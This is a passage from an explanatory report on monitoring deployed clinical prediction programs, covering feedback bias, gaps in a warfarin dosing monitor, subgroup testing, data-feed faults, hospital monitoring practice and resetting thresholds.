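- **No overconfidence.** For every kind of patient, the predicted risk is no more extreme than the true risk, apart from a small tolerance. A prediction of 80% would fail if the true risk was 70% and the tolerance was two percentage points.

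All three concern what would happen if every patient received a given option, but the record shows each patient's outcome under only one. Estimating the missing outcomes can require two assumptions. Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option.

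| Criterion | If clinicians choose the treatment | If researchers randomise it |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Exchangeability and positivity | Positivity |
| Accuracy in subgroups | Exchangeability and positivity | Positivity |
| No overconfidence | Exchangeability | Neither |

Researchers can ensure positivity by giving every patient some chance of each option. When clinicians choose the treatment, the two accuracy criteria also require a period between deployment and monitoring in which the hospital only learns how clinicians decide. The overconfidence criterion doesn't require this period because it checks each prediction for the treatment the patient received. If the predictions are close enough for every kind of patient, they are also close enough on average among those who got an appointment.

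Feng and colleagues then simulated a sudden change after 500 patients. The change raised or lowered risks under only one of the two treatment options, by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for everyone or for about a third to two fifths of patients. Each monitor had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

A monitor that did not account for the feedback was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, partly because its measure of accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began using the program. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that did account for the feedback, the one testing for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its advantage was largest when the change was small or affected fewer patients.

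Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, because the simulated clinicians seldom booked appointments and randomisation produced more of them. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without an appointment. The researchers consider the overconfidence test on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this program, provided the program is well calibrated to begin with.

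That recommendation depends on exchangeability, which the simulation guaranteed. The simulated clinicians chose treatment using only the program's predictions, according to an earlier version of the paper that gives the full settings, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023). Real clinicians also notice that a patient looks unwell or lives alone, and often nobody records these observations.

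An earlier method, described in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), needs a weaker assumption. It monitors only untreated patients and compares outcomes over time among those with the same predicted risk. Suppose clinicians treat the sickest patients, so that untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of 25%. If that five-point gap stays constant, a rise from 25% to 35% among the untreated still indicates a ten-point rise overall. The comparison fails if clinicians change how they choose whom to treat. In the worst case in the paper's simulations, this lowered the chance of detecting a change by 30%.

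Ansari and colleagues object that this method becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the bias is greatest. The 2022 simulations only partly support this objection. Heavy trust caused long delays in detecting a change that mainly affected high-risk patients, because clinicians had treated nearly all of them. Trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

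### What each remedy costs

Recording what clinicians did is the easiest remedy, and most of the others depend on it. For warfarin, the record would include the recommendation, whether the clinician saw it and the dose ordered. This raises few ethical concerns beyond the usual care with patient data, but it doesn't remove any bias by itself. Ansari and colleagues point out that adding treatment to the model's inputs can make matters worse. Clinicians treat sicker patients, so a model may associate treatment with high risk and predict more events just when treatment is preventing them.

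Comparing patients within treatment groups doesn't change anyone's care either, but it discards data. In the sepsis example, only 20 flagged patients went untreated. If clinicians chose which patients to treat at random, about 12 of those 20 would develop sepsis, which matches the true rate of 60%. If they treated the sickest first, fewer of the 20 would develop it, and the program would look worse than it is. The comparison also becomes harder as clinicians trust the program more, because treating 95 of 100 flagged patients leaves only five untreated patients to study.

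Weighting can correct for the choice of patients if the hospital has recorded the reasons for it. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients are frail, with an 80% risk of sepsis, and the other half have a 40% risk. Clinicians treat 90% of the frail patients and 70% of the others. That leaves five frail patients untreated, four of whom develop sepsis, and 15 others, six of whom do. The raw rate is 10 in 20, or 50%. With the same weighting as for the sampled records earlier, each untreated frail patient counts ten times and each of the others 3.33 times:

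(4 × 10 + 6 × 3.33) / 100 ≈ 60%

The result is correct on average, but one more frail patient with sepsis would raise it by ten percentage points. If clinicians treated every frail patient, no weight could replace the missing cases. Feng and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the program becomes more accurate. If nobody records frailty, the weights will be wrong without any sign of it.

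Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the extra treatment prevented and add them back. The corrected share of correct warnings is

observed share − (effect of the program on the event rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the first example, clinicians treated 80 of 1,000 patients and reduced their average risk by 45 percentage points. The program's effect is therefore −0.08 × 0.45 = −0.036, and the corrected share is 0.24 + 0.036/0.10, or 60%. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected measures closely followed the true ones. But the hospital needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If it estimated the reduction at only 30 points, the corrected share would be 48%, and the program would still appear to have deteriorated. The method also assumes that the program influences clinicians only through its warnings and makes one prediction per patient.

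Hiding the warnings for a small random sample of patients requires the fewest assumptions but raises the most serious ethical concerns. To estimate the share of correct warnings to within about ten percentage points, the hospital needs roughly 100 flagged patients whose warnings were hidden. Since the program flags one patient in ten, the hospital would have to hide its output for 1,000 patients, or 5% of the next 20,000. By the earlier figures, about 36 people would develop sepsis who would have avoided it had their clinicians seen the warning. This is difficult to justify once a program is part of normal care, and the hospital would have to repeat it to keep monitoring.

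A trial before full adoption is easier to defend, because nobody yet knows whether the program helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the program to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' health with that of the other clinicians' patients. The comparison measures the program's effect on patients directly, but a poor result could mean that the predictions were wrong, clinicians ignored them or the treatment didn't work.

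With warfarin, a hospital can use a patient's stable dose to check a recommendation even if nobody followed it, so it doesn't need to withhold recommendations to measure their accuracy. Withholding them would be useful for measuring anchoring. If a random half of patients received the usual starting dose without a recommendation from the program, both halves should still need the same dose on average, so a difference in their stable doses would show how much the recommendation affects the label. With doses as variable as those in the Thai study, detecting an average difference of 5% would take about 1,100 labelled patients in each half. The 20-hospital network starts enough patients in about three months, allowing for missing labels.

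## Failures the monitor can detect and failures it misses

The warfarin monitor counts an error only when the program recommends "low" for a patient who needs a high dose, or the reverse. It can therefore detect a failure only if enough of these errors occur in patients whose labels arrive. Many plausible failures produce few such errors, and some make the program look safer.

### What the specifications leave out

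Bastani's warfarin monitor would not detect a deployed program that had started recommending "medium" for everyone, even though he plots always-"medium" as a baseline in his evaluation. Such a program makes no errors of either kind, so it is certain to pass the high-dose test once 72 high-dose patients have labels, while a good program often fails with so few.

A fault could lower the measured error rate. If genetic results stop reaching the program, the forest has less information and its scores may move closer together. Fewer scores then clear the thresholds, more patients get "medium", and the error rate falls.

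As a remedy, a hospital could adapt Bastani's check on how often the image program avoids its slower network. It would assert that the warfarin program recommends "low" or "high" for at least 20% of patients. This check requires no labels, and the algorithm can set the required share from old data. If the usual share is 30%, the chance that 40 patients in a row all get "medium" is below one in a million. Forty patients arrive in under two days in the 20-hospital network and in four weeks at the hospital with ten new patients a week.

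A program that handed out "low" and "high" at random would satisfy this assertion, so the hospital also needs one about accuracy. Always choosing "medium" would be right for 54% of patients. If the program is right for 65%, about 170 labels give a 90% chance of showing that it does better than that. Every patient's label counts towards this test, so it needs far fewer patients than the high-dose specification.

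A recommendation can also be in the right category and still lead to a bad dose. Suppose clinicians treat "medium" as 35 mg a week. A patient who needs 22 mg starts 59% too high, and one who needs 48 mg starts 27% too low, but the monitor counts both recommendations as correct. The low category is wider in relative terms, so a patient who needs 7 mg a week could start on 21 mg, three times the right dose.

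These assertions would fill the gaps, with percentages that are only examples:

| Failure | Added assertion | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets "medium" | At least 20% of patients get "low" or "high" | None |
| The program is no better than always choosing "medium" | More than 54% of recommendations are the right category | All patients |
| Too many doses are one category too high | At most half of low-dose patients get "medium" or "high" | Low-dose patients |
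| The dose is wrong within the right category | The usual starting dose for the category is within 20% of the stable dose for at least 40% of patients | All patients, in milligrams |

Adding assertions requires little extra data. If the two original specifications and the three new ones that use labels split a failure allowance of 5% equally, each gets 1%. The minimum number of relevant patients for the high-dose test then rises from 72 to 90.

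### One failure at a time

The next table assumes the original two specifications and the 20-hospital network, which starts 200 patients a week.

| Failure | Do stable doses reveal it? | Time to detect it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patient population | Yes, if the overall error rate passes 5% | 7 weeks at a 20% error rate, 21 weeks at 10% | Error rates by clinic |
| New drug interaction | Mostly only if the dose needed more than doubles or halves | As above, if many patients take the drug | INR relative to dose |
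| Data-feed fault | Often not | Possibly never | Missing inputs, within days |
| Slow drift | Yes, but late | About 20 months after the rate passes 5%, in the example below | Error rates by year |
| Two-week fault | Only if the monitor groups patients by start date | About 12 weeks | Missing inputs, if the fault affects them |
| Rare severe error | As single cases, but hardly in the error rate | Months | Review of each case |
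| One patient's error | Yes, but too late to help | About 5 weeks | The patient's INR |

A new patient population is the easiest of these failures to detect if it replaces the old one, as in Bastani's test on minority patients. If it is only added to the old one, the average may stay within the limit and the monitor would miss the change.

Whether the monitor detects a new drug interaction depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a drug that isn't among the program's inputs lowers the required dose by 22%, as amiodarone does. A patient who would have needed 50 mg a week now needs 39 mg. The program still recommends "high" and the label is "medium", so the recommendation is off by one category and the monitor counts no error. A drug with this effect adds a counted error only where the program was already wrong by one category. A drug has to cut the requirement by at least 57% to turn a high-dose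 patient into a low-dose one. Rifampin raised the dose by a median of 165% in the eight patients described earlier, which is enough to turn a low-dose patient who needs 20 mg a week into a high-dose patient who needs 53 mg.

A hospital can simulate such cases before they happen. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) build a simulation from existing records, with an equation for how each variable depends on others. They then strengthen or weaken one relationship in steps until the classifier's performance falls below a chosen level. On data from a survey of mental health in the technology industry, this method found weaknesses that standard statistical monitors missed. A hospital could simulate drugs that lower the required warfarin dose by 10%, 20% and so on, and record which assertions fail at each step. The method covers only the changes that someone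 thinks to simulate.

Data-feed faults can last for years. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) describes four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In one, an alert that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone stopped working after the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the paper's lead author noticed the fault by chance while demonstrating the software. The consultancy ThinkReliability dates the fault from 2009 to February 2013. A missing alert is particularly hard to detect because nobody is expecting it. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, reports that most of the health systems in the paper's survey had had at least one malfunction in the previous 12 months.

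After the same change of identifier, a warfarin program that uses amiodarone as an input would treat everyone on the drug as if they weren't taking it and overestimate their dose by about 28%. That error is again usually too small to produce a counted error. A check on the inputs would work better. If 5% of patients normally take amiodarone, the chance of finding none among 200 is about one in 28,000, so the network would have strong evidence within a week.

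Some faults leave no gap in the data. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the route by which patients take a drug, causing both false alerts and missed ones. A common cause was a list of drug codes that included forms that don't enter the bloodstream. A warfarin program with such a list might lower the dose for someone using antibiotic eye drops. Similar faults tend to recur across organisations, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, so a network that finds one at a single hospital should check its other hospitals.

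Slow drift shows up in the labels, but averaging over past patients delays the alarm. If the error rate among high-dose patients starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year, it passes the 5% limit after three years. The average since the start doesn't reach 5% until year six, when the current rate is 8%. With a one-year window, the network would have about 1,050 high-dose labels, and a single harm-alarm test would need about 65 errors (6.2%) to trigger. The window's average reaches that level about 20 months after the rate passes the limit. The hospital with ten new patients a week would have only 53 labels in its window and would need six errors, which it should expect only after almost ten years of drift.

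A short-lived fault ends before most of its labels arrive. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 20% for two weeks and then returns to normal. The network starts 52 high-dose patients in that time, and the program recommends "low" for about ten of them. Over the 12 weeks after the fault begins, about 240 high-dose labels arrive. About 39 belong to patients who started during the fault, and eight of those are errors. The other 200 or so include four errors. The overall error rate is 12 in 240, or 5%, which is no evidence of harm.

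Grouping patients by start date reveals the fault. A program with an error rate at the 5% limit would make eight or more errors in 39 patients only about once in 1,700 groups. Even if the network tests 26 groups in a year, the chance of a false alarm that year is about 1.5%. At the single hospital, the same fault would affect two or three high-dose patients and probably cause at most one wrong recommendation, so no statistical test would find it.

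An error rate is a poor measure of rare, severe errors. Under the low-dose specification, "high" is equally wrong for a patient who needs 20 mg a week and one who needs 7 mg, though the second patient is in more danger. At the 5% limit, the program could recommend "high" for about 170 low-dose patients a year across the network. If the most dangerous of these errors rose from one in 10,000 patients to one in 1,000, the low-dose error rate would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points, but the network would go from about one such case a year to ten. Staff who review every case would notice the increase within months.

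A monitor of error rates does not protect an individual patient, because the specification allows some errors and half of all stable doses take more than five weeks to arrive. White's patient, whose doctor kept raising the dose, had an INR above 9 on day 6. Only the INR tests and the clinician who reads them can help such a patient in time.

### Averages that hide groups

Suppose the program gives a low dose to 2% of most high-dose patients but to everyone in a group that makes up 3% of them. The overall rate is

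0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 100% ≈ 4.9%

which is within the limit. A group that makes up a tenth of high-dose patients could have an error rate of 32% before the average reached 5%.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, simulated this problem with hospital alarms for low blood oxygen. A rule required staff to record an intervention within a set time after at least 90% of alarms. A machine-learning model proposed a longer time window, and a test determined whether the revised rule was acceptable. Overall, 95.3% of 30,000 simulated alarms met the revised rule, compared with only 60.8% of the critical alarms, which made up 9.9% of the total. A test of the overall rate accepted the revision after 3,321 alarms, but a test that also required 90% success among critical alarms never accepted it.

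Lanotte chose the success rates for both groups, so the simulation shows that an overall test can miss such a failure, not how often this happens in hospitals. The model that proposed the revision received only overall success rates. A hospital could make the same mistake by adjusting its thresholds to improve an average. In another experiment, every response in the protected group failed, but the overall test still accepted the revision in all 200 runs when the group made up 1%, 3% or 5% of cases.

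The remedy is to test each group separately, but the number of patients required grows quickly. The table gives the minimum for the high-dose specification, with no errors allowed, groups of equal size and a failure allowance of 0.025 divided among the groups:

| Groups | Number of groups | High-dose patients per group | All patients | Time in the network | Time in one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
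| Everyone together | 1 | 72 | about 550 | 3 weeks | 1 year |
| By sex | 2 | 86 | about 1,320 | 7 weeks | 2.5 years |
| By sex and three age bands | 6 | 107 | about 4,940 | 25 weeks | 9.5 years |
| By sex, three age bands and four racial groups | 24 | 134 | about 24,700 | 2.4 years | 48 years |

These times exclude label delay and missing labels. Most of the increase comes from filling every group, not from dividing the failure allowance. A hospital that accepts the program only if every group passes can use 0.05 for each test, but filling 24 groups of 59 patients still requires about 10,900 patients in all. Real groups also differ in size, and the smallest takes longest to fill. For example, few Asian patients need a high dose, so a high-dose test for them could take many times longer than the times in the table.

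The number of outcomes needed also depends on the statistical method. Lanotte calculates that a group needs 928 outcomes without a failure to show a success rate of at least 90%, which means 92,800 cases overall if the group makes up 1% of them. A one-off binomial test with the same failure allowance would need only 42 outcomes. Lanotte's bound requires many more because it allows a check after every outcome, doesn't assume that outcomes are independent, and is loose. In a simulation with a true success rate of 98%, it needed a median of 1,461 outcomes, compared with 240 for an exact test that also allowed repeated checks but assumed independence.

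Harm alarms have the opposite problem, because more groups mean more false alarms. If each of 24 independent groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 71%. Dividing the 5% allowance among the groups raises the betting score's threshold from 20 to 480, which roughly doubles the evidence each group needs. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, applies CUSUM to a measure of how much error rates differ between groups. The paper reports little earlier work of this kind in clinical AI and describes its own as an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

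A hospital with few patients therefore has to choose a small number of groups in advance. For warfarin, it could start with groups in which it already has reason to expect errors, such as patients of African ancestry, who often have gene variants that routine tests omit.

### Group records that arrive late

A test by racial group also requires each patient's race, which may not be on record when the label arrives. Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 US primary care practices whose race was eventually recorded. Race was recorded late for over 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. That delay is longer than the median of 36 or 37 days to a stable INR in the Asian warfarin trial, so a monitor might receive a patient's stable dose before the patient's race.

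The researchers repeated an assessment of health outcomes for the first quarter of 2018 as more race records arrived. At the end of the quarter, 41% of patients had no race on record. The early figures understated the share of patients with various diagnoses and tests by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Some comparisons between groups also changed. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and those of Asian or Pacific Island descent, but the complete data showed a gap of more than five points. For individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

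Patients with late records were older and less healthy and visited more often, so leaving them out biased the results. Guessing race from names and addresses did not reliably reduce the errors. The delays are measured to the date when a central registry received the information, which a clinic may have recorded earlier. A warfarin program that uses race as an input should have it on day one, but if it is missing, the recommendation is affected as well as the test.

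### Input changes and the cause of an alarm

Harm can occur without a change in the inputs, as the untested gene variants show, and a change in the inputs doesn't always cause harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis from age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change, but the predictions may improve because young adults were common in the training data and their risk is easier to predict. If many much older patients arrive, the model has to make predictions for people unlike those in its training data. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the errors increase even though patients' ages stay the same.

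WATCH is a monitor designed to distinguish these cases. For each new label, it measures how far off the prediction was and ranks that error among the errors on stored cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A betting score rises when some ranks occur too often. When the mix of patients changes mildly, WATCH gives more weight to stored cases that resemble the new patients. If the share of young adults doubles, for instance, each stored young adult counts about twice as much relative to the rest.

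A separate score uses only the inputs. It triggers the reweighting and helps to identify the cause of an alarm:

| Input score | Main score | WATCH's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | A mild change in patients, to which the monitor has adapted |
| High | Alarm | Patients too different from the stored cases |
| Low | Alarm | A changed relation between inputs and outcome |

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed without making the prediction ranges less reliable. WATCH raised no alarm, while an older version without reweighting did. The researchers then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets and compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which track the error rate directly. The table gives the average number of cases from the change to the alarm:

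| Dataset | WATCH | Error-rate test | WATCH with restarts | Error-rate test with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The tests without restarts had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and those with restarts were set to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. Without restarts, WATCH was more than three times as fast as the other method, but this advantage mostly disappeared on two of the three datasets when both methods could restart. The researchers later corrected the underlying theory by adding an assumption that new cases don't depend on the order of earlier ones, and they report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

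For warfarin, WATCH could use every patient's stable dose in milligrams, not just the labels of the 13% who need a high dose. But its main score can't respond until those doses arrive, and it tests whether the pattern of errors has changed, not whether the program has exceeded its 5% limit. An alarm would therefore be a reason to check the specifications, but it wouldn't prove that the program had broken one.

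The diagnosis can also be wrong when two things change together. Suppose a tuberculosis clinic joins the network and brings younger patients, many of them on rifampin, which the program doesn't use as an input. Both scores rise, so WATCH would attribute the alarm to unfamiliar patients. Staff might then collect more data on young patients when the real problem was that the program didn't account for rifampin.

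### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from the warfarin monitor establishes, up to its failure allowance, that too many recommendations disagreed with the eventual labels, but it does not identify the cause. The program may have become worse, the hospital may have changed its definition of a stable dose, or clinicians may have started aiming for a different INR. Lanotte likewise notes that a clinical monitor alone can't distinguish a real decline in safety from a rule that no longer suits the way a ward works.

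An overall alarm also does not identify which patients are affected. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, note that a model's performance rarely declines uniformly. Their method, SHIFT, searches for any subgroup with an unacceptably large decline, then tests whether a change in particular variables can explain it. In their experiments, targeted corrections based on the results reduced the decline.

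Even a correct diagnosis leaves some patients unidentified. If the network's error rate jumps to 10%, the program will have recommended "low" for about 55 high-dose patients by the alarm in week 21, but only about 33 of them will have labels. The other 22 will still be in follow-up or will have left treatment, and some may never have a stable dose.

The alarm also does not show whether anyone was harmed, since clinicians may have overruled the program. Of the 33 known errors, about seven would have occurred even at the old rate of 2%. To learn how many patients bled or had a clot, staff have to read the records of everyone who received a wrong recommendation and check the dose each patient took.

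## Monitoring in hospitals and the response to an alarm

When an alarm sounds, staff have to work out what the program recommended to each patient and what it knew at the time, often months afterwards. An ordinary medical record shows the dose a patient took, but it may not show the recommendation, and someone may since have corrected the information behind it. The hospital therefore needs its own record of every recommendation:

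| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Program version and thresholds | Checking whether the errors began with a software change |
| Inputs exactly as the program received them | Finding missing or wrong data |
| The forest's three scores | Trying out other thresholds on the same patients |
| The recommendation, and whether the clinician saw it | Separating the program's errors from the clinicians' decisions |
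| The dose ordered | Finding the patients who were at risk |
| Patient identifier and start date | Linking to later INRs, bleeds and the stable dose |

### Joining predictions to later results at Stanford

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe *DEPLOYR*, software that runs researchers' models inside the medical record system at Stanford Health Care. Each time a model makes a prediction, DEPLOYR saves it in a database with the inputs, the time and the patient's identifier. Another piece of code, the label extractor, runs on a schedule and looks for the outcome. For a model that predicts unplanned readmission, the extractor takes the stored discharge time and checks whether the patient came back within 30 days. It pairs the outcome with the prediction, and a dashboard calculates the model's performance overall and by demographic group.

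In Bastani's listing, this step is called `obtain_result`, and the hospital has to write it. A warfarin extractor could run every night. For each patient without a label, it would fetch the doses and INRs since the start date, check them against the hospital's definition of a stable dose, and save the dose if they met it. If the patient had stopped taking warfarin, it would save the reason, the last dose and the last INR. Identifying a stable dose is harder than finding a readmission, which is a single event with a date.

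The extractor can also break. If the laboratory adopts a new code for the INR test, the extractor finds no results, so the labels stop and the monitor has no errors to count. The 20-hospital network has 200 new patients a week, of whom 78% eventually get a label, so it should receive about 156 labels a week. Counting the labels as they arrive would reveal the fault within days.

Corbin and colleagues tested DEPLOYR in a silent trial, in which models make predictions about current patients but clinicians don't see the predictions. They ran 12 random forests, the same type of predictor as Bastani's, from 11 January to 15 February 2023. When a clinician signed an order for a blood test, a forest predicted whether a particular result, such as sodium, would be abnormal. The cloud computing cost less than $300. Staff are probably the larger expense, because a hospital needs people to maintain the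 data connections, monitor the models, keep everything working when the record system is upgraded, and handle network security.

All 12 models did worse in the silent trial than on stored records, with the AUC falling by about 0.05 on average. It fell most for sodium, from 0.79 to 0.71, and least for calcium, from 0.80 to 0.79, a drop that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that the patients may have changed, that the live data may not have matched the research database used for training, or that some information in the stored records wasn't yet available at the time of prediction.

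A warfarin program could easily have that last problem. If a genetic test takes three days but the database files the result under the date of the blood sample, old records will look as if the program had the result on day one.

Corbin and colleagues recommend using silent-trial results for the final decision on whether to deploy a model. Five weeks were enough for their trial because blood test results come back quickly. In five weeks, a silent trial of a warfarin program in the 20-hospital network would produce about 26 labels from high-dose patients, but a safety certificate needs 72.

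### Two years of monitoring at Mayo Clinic

Control Tower is a model that estimates which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care. In the protocol for a trial of the system, *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, a human operator reviews the model's predictions and records an assessment. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data science team monitored the model.

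Four team members took monthly turns checking a dashboard on Mondays, to catch weekend faults, and on Thursdays, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The model's developer was not on the rota because their main task was to retrain the model when necessary.

The team had no true labels, so the dashboard compared the last two weeks of predicted risks and inputs with the training data. It also showed missing values and the number of predictions per day, normally about 80,000. It marked an input in red if a statistical test found a change at the 5% level. The model had 126 inputs, so if each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about six inputs would be red even when nothing had changed. The dashboard ranked the inputs by their importance to the model, which helped the team decide which changes to investigate.

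Faust and colleagues list 14 faults from August 2019 to May 2023. They compiled the list from emails, so it can't show how often faults occurred. Almost all were infrastructure problems, such as a slow database, a change in data format or a server restart that nobody had told the team about. The team resolved most problems the same day.

One fault altered an input without stopping the model. Tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, appeared to fall gradually on the dashboard because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The team linked the new code to the old input, but this repair also shifted the model's scores. A dashboard like Mayo's would also help find missing genetic or amiodarone data in a warfarin program.

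The team used four colours to show clinicians the system's status. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant the predictions might be less reliable, for example because they were a day old, and clinicians could use them at their own discretion. Red meant a serious fault, such as a completely missing input, and clinicians were not to use the tool until the team had fixed it.

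Deciding when to act was more subjective. Faust and colleagues note that one team member might ignore a 5% shift in an input while another would want to respond immediately, so the team discussed such changes by email. A harm alarm with a limit fixed in advance removes some of this subjectivity, but staff still have to decide how to respond.

Neither Control Tower nor Stanford's silent trial involved drug doses, and Bastani ran his warfarin monitor only on stored records. Applying the two hospitals' experience to warfarin therefore involves some guesswork.

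### From checking the data to changing the program

Staff should begin with the data feed, because faults there are common and often quick to fix. They can run the stored inputs through the stored version of the program. If the results differ from the recorded recommendations, something in the software has changed. If they match, staff can compare the stored inputs with a few dozen patients' charts to look for missing drugs or genetic results. They should also check whether the hospital has changed its definition of a stable dose.

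The next step is to review individual patients, starting with those still in follow-up, because staff can still help them. If the program recommended "low" and the patient's INR is still below 2 after two weeks, the patient may be taking too little warfarin. Staff can then compare the cases with known errors, which may reveal a common cause, such as one clinic or one drug.

If the errors are dangerous or the cause remains unclear, the hospital should stop showing recommendations to clinicians without waiting for the review to finish. If the errors all come from one clinic, suspending the program there may be enough. In the Stanford trial, the models did better when they had more of their inputs. Corbin and colleagues suggest making no prediction when too many are missing, so a warfarin program could also withhold its recommendation until the genetic results arrive.

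Recommending "medium" to everyone would satisfy both specifications, but some patients would start on far too much or too little. Going back to clinicians' usual way of choosing a dose is probably safer.

A suspended warfarin program should keep running with its recommendations hidden from clinicians, so that the hospital can still compare them with stable doses without exposing patients to the program's errors.

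If the data feed is sound and the patients have changed, the program has to change too. Setting new thresholds is the smaller change because it alters only two numbers, while retraining replaces the whole forest.

### Choosing new thresholds

Bastani uses the same algorithm to set thresholds before deployment and to reset them from later labels. It relies on the binomial count from the monitor's test. To reset the threshold for "low", it does the following:

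1. Take the n labelled patients who needed a high dose and list their "low" scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find k, the largest number of errors with which a program could pass the test on n patients.
3. Set the threshold just above the score in position k + 1.

At most k of these patients can then receive "low". This is the least cautious threshold that the labels support. In the following example, the three highest scores are 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58, and they stay the highest as more labels arrive. The error limit is 5% and the failure allowance is 0.025 for each specification.

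| Labels from high-dose patients | Errors allowed (k) | New threshold for "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 72 | None possible | The program never recommends "low" |
| 72 | 0 | Just above 0.71 |
| 110 | 1 | Just above 0.64 |
| 142 | 2 | Just above 0.58 |

With fewer than 72 labels, no value of k exists, so the algorithm sets the threshold to infinity, and patients who would have received "low" receive "medium".

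The guarantee holds even though the algorithm looks at the labels to choose a threshold, because raising the threshold can only remove errors. At some boundary value, the program's true error rate is exactly 5%. The algorithm can choose a threshold below that boundary only if k or fewer of the n high-dose patients have scores above the boundary. Each of these patients has a 5% chance of such a score, so by the binomial calculation, the probability that k or fewer do is at most 0.025.

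In the earlier example of a jump to a 10% error rate, the 20-hospital network had 334 high-dose labels when the alarm sounded, including about 33 errors. For 334 patients, k is 8, so the algorithm would raise the threshold until only eight of those 33 patients would still have received "low".

The single hospital is worse off. After the error rate jumps to 20%, 49 high-dose labels are enough to raise the alarm but too few to support any threshold. The program would stop recommending "low" until 23 more labels arrived, about five months later.

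These labels have to come from patients treated after the change, since older labels describe a different population. They also shouldn't come mainly from patients who stabilised quickly, or the new threshold could be too low.

New thresholds can't supply information that the forest lacks. If most of the errors involve patients on rifampin, which isn't among the program's inputs, the forest can't tell those patients from others. Only a very high threshold would prevent the errors, and it would also withhold correct recommendations from many patients who need a low dose. Retraining the forest with rifampin as an input addresses the cause, provided the hospital has enough patients on the drug.

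### Testing the changed program

Running the binomial test again on the same 334 labels would prove nothing new, because the algorithm has set the threshold so that these patients include eight errors, the most the test allows. The program would pass however badly it performed on other patients.

A retrained forest usually gives good scores to patients whose labels it has learned from, so a threshold set on those patients could be too low for new ones. Bastani therefore requires separate labels for building a program and for setting its thresholds. If the retrained program is also tested independently, it needs three separate groups of patients.

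The hospital can assign patients to groups at random on day one. If the network had assigned one group for resetting the threshold and another for testing it, each group would have had about 167 high-dose labels at the time of the alarm. A reset with that many labels allows two errors, and the resulting threshold has a true error rate of about 1.8% on average. A program with that rate has only a 42% chance of passing the test on the other 167 patients.

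The network could instead use all 334 labels for the reset and wait for new ones. Patients still in follow-up at the reset can count towards the new test, because the monitor can apply the new thresholds to their stored scores. They should not make up the whole test, though, since they took longest to stabilise.

The test of the new version starts with error counts of zero and a betting score of 1. Each reset adds another chance of choosing a threshold that is too low, so a hospital that plans regular resets should divide the failure allowance among them, as it would for repeated tests.

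### Models that update themselves

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tested models that start their own updates. The models predicted whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 would survive for 28 days. They were trained on 7,346 patients from the New York area in spring 2020 and tested on 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. Survival rose from 77% in the early patients to 89% in the later ones, so a model that was never updated came to underestimate survival. The AUC of their main model fell only from 0.77 to 0.76, but the average gap between its predictions and the observed risk grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

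After every 500 new patients, the self-updating version checked the latest 2,000 and made a correction whenever the gap exceeded three points. This reduced the overall gap to 1.6 points. The correction kept the same predictors and used two numbers to adjust the predictions. Refitting the model's coefficients reduced the gap to 1.4 points but gave a slightly lower AUC. This supports trying a small change before retraining, although the result concerns predicted risks, not dosing thresholds.

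Levy and colleagues used only outcomes that would have been available at the time, after the full 28 days of follow-up. They found that a method without this delay gave overly optimistic results. But they tested the updates on recorded data from a pandemic in which survival changed unusually fast. The three-point trigger also has no stated probability of a false alarm. A window of 2,000 patients would cover ten weeks in the warfarin network and almost four years in the single hospital.

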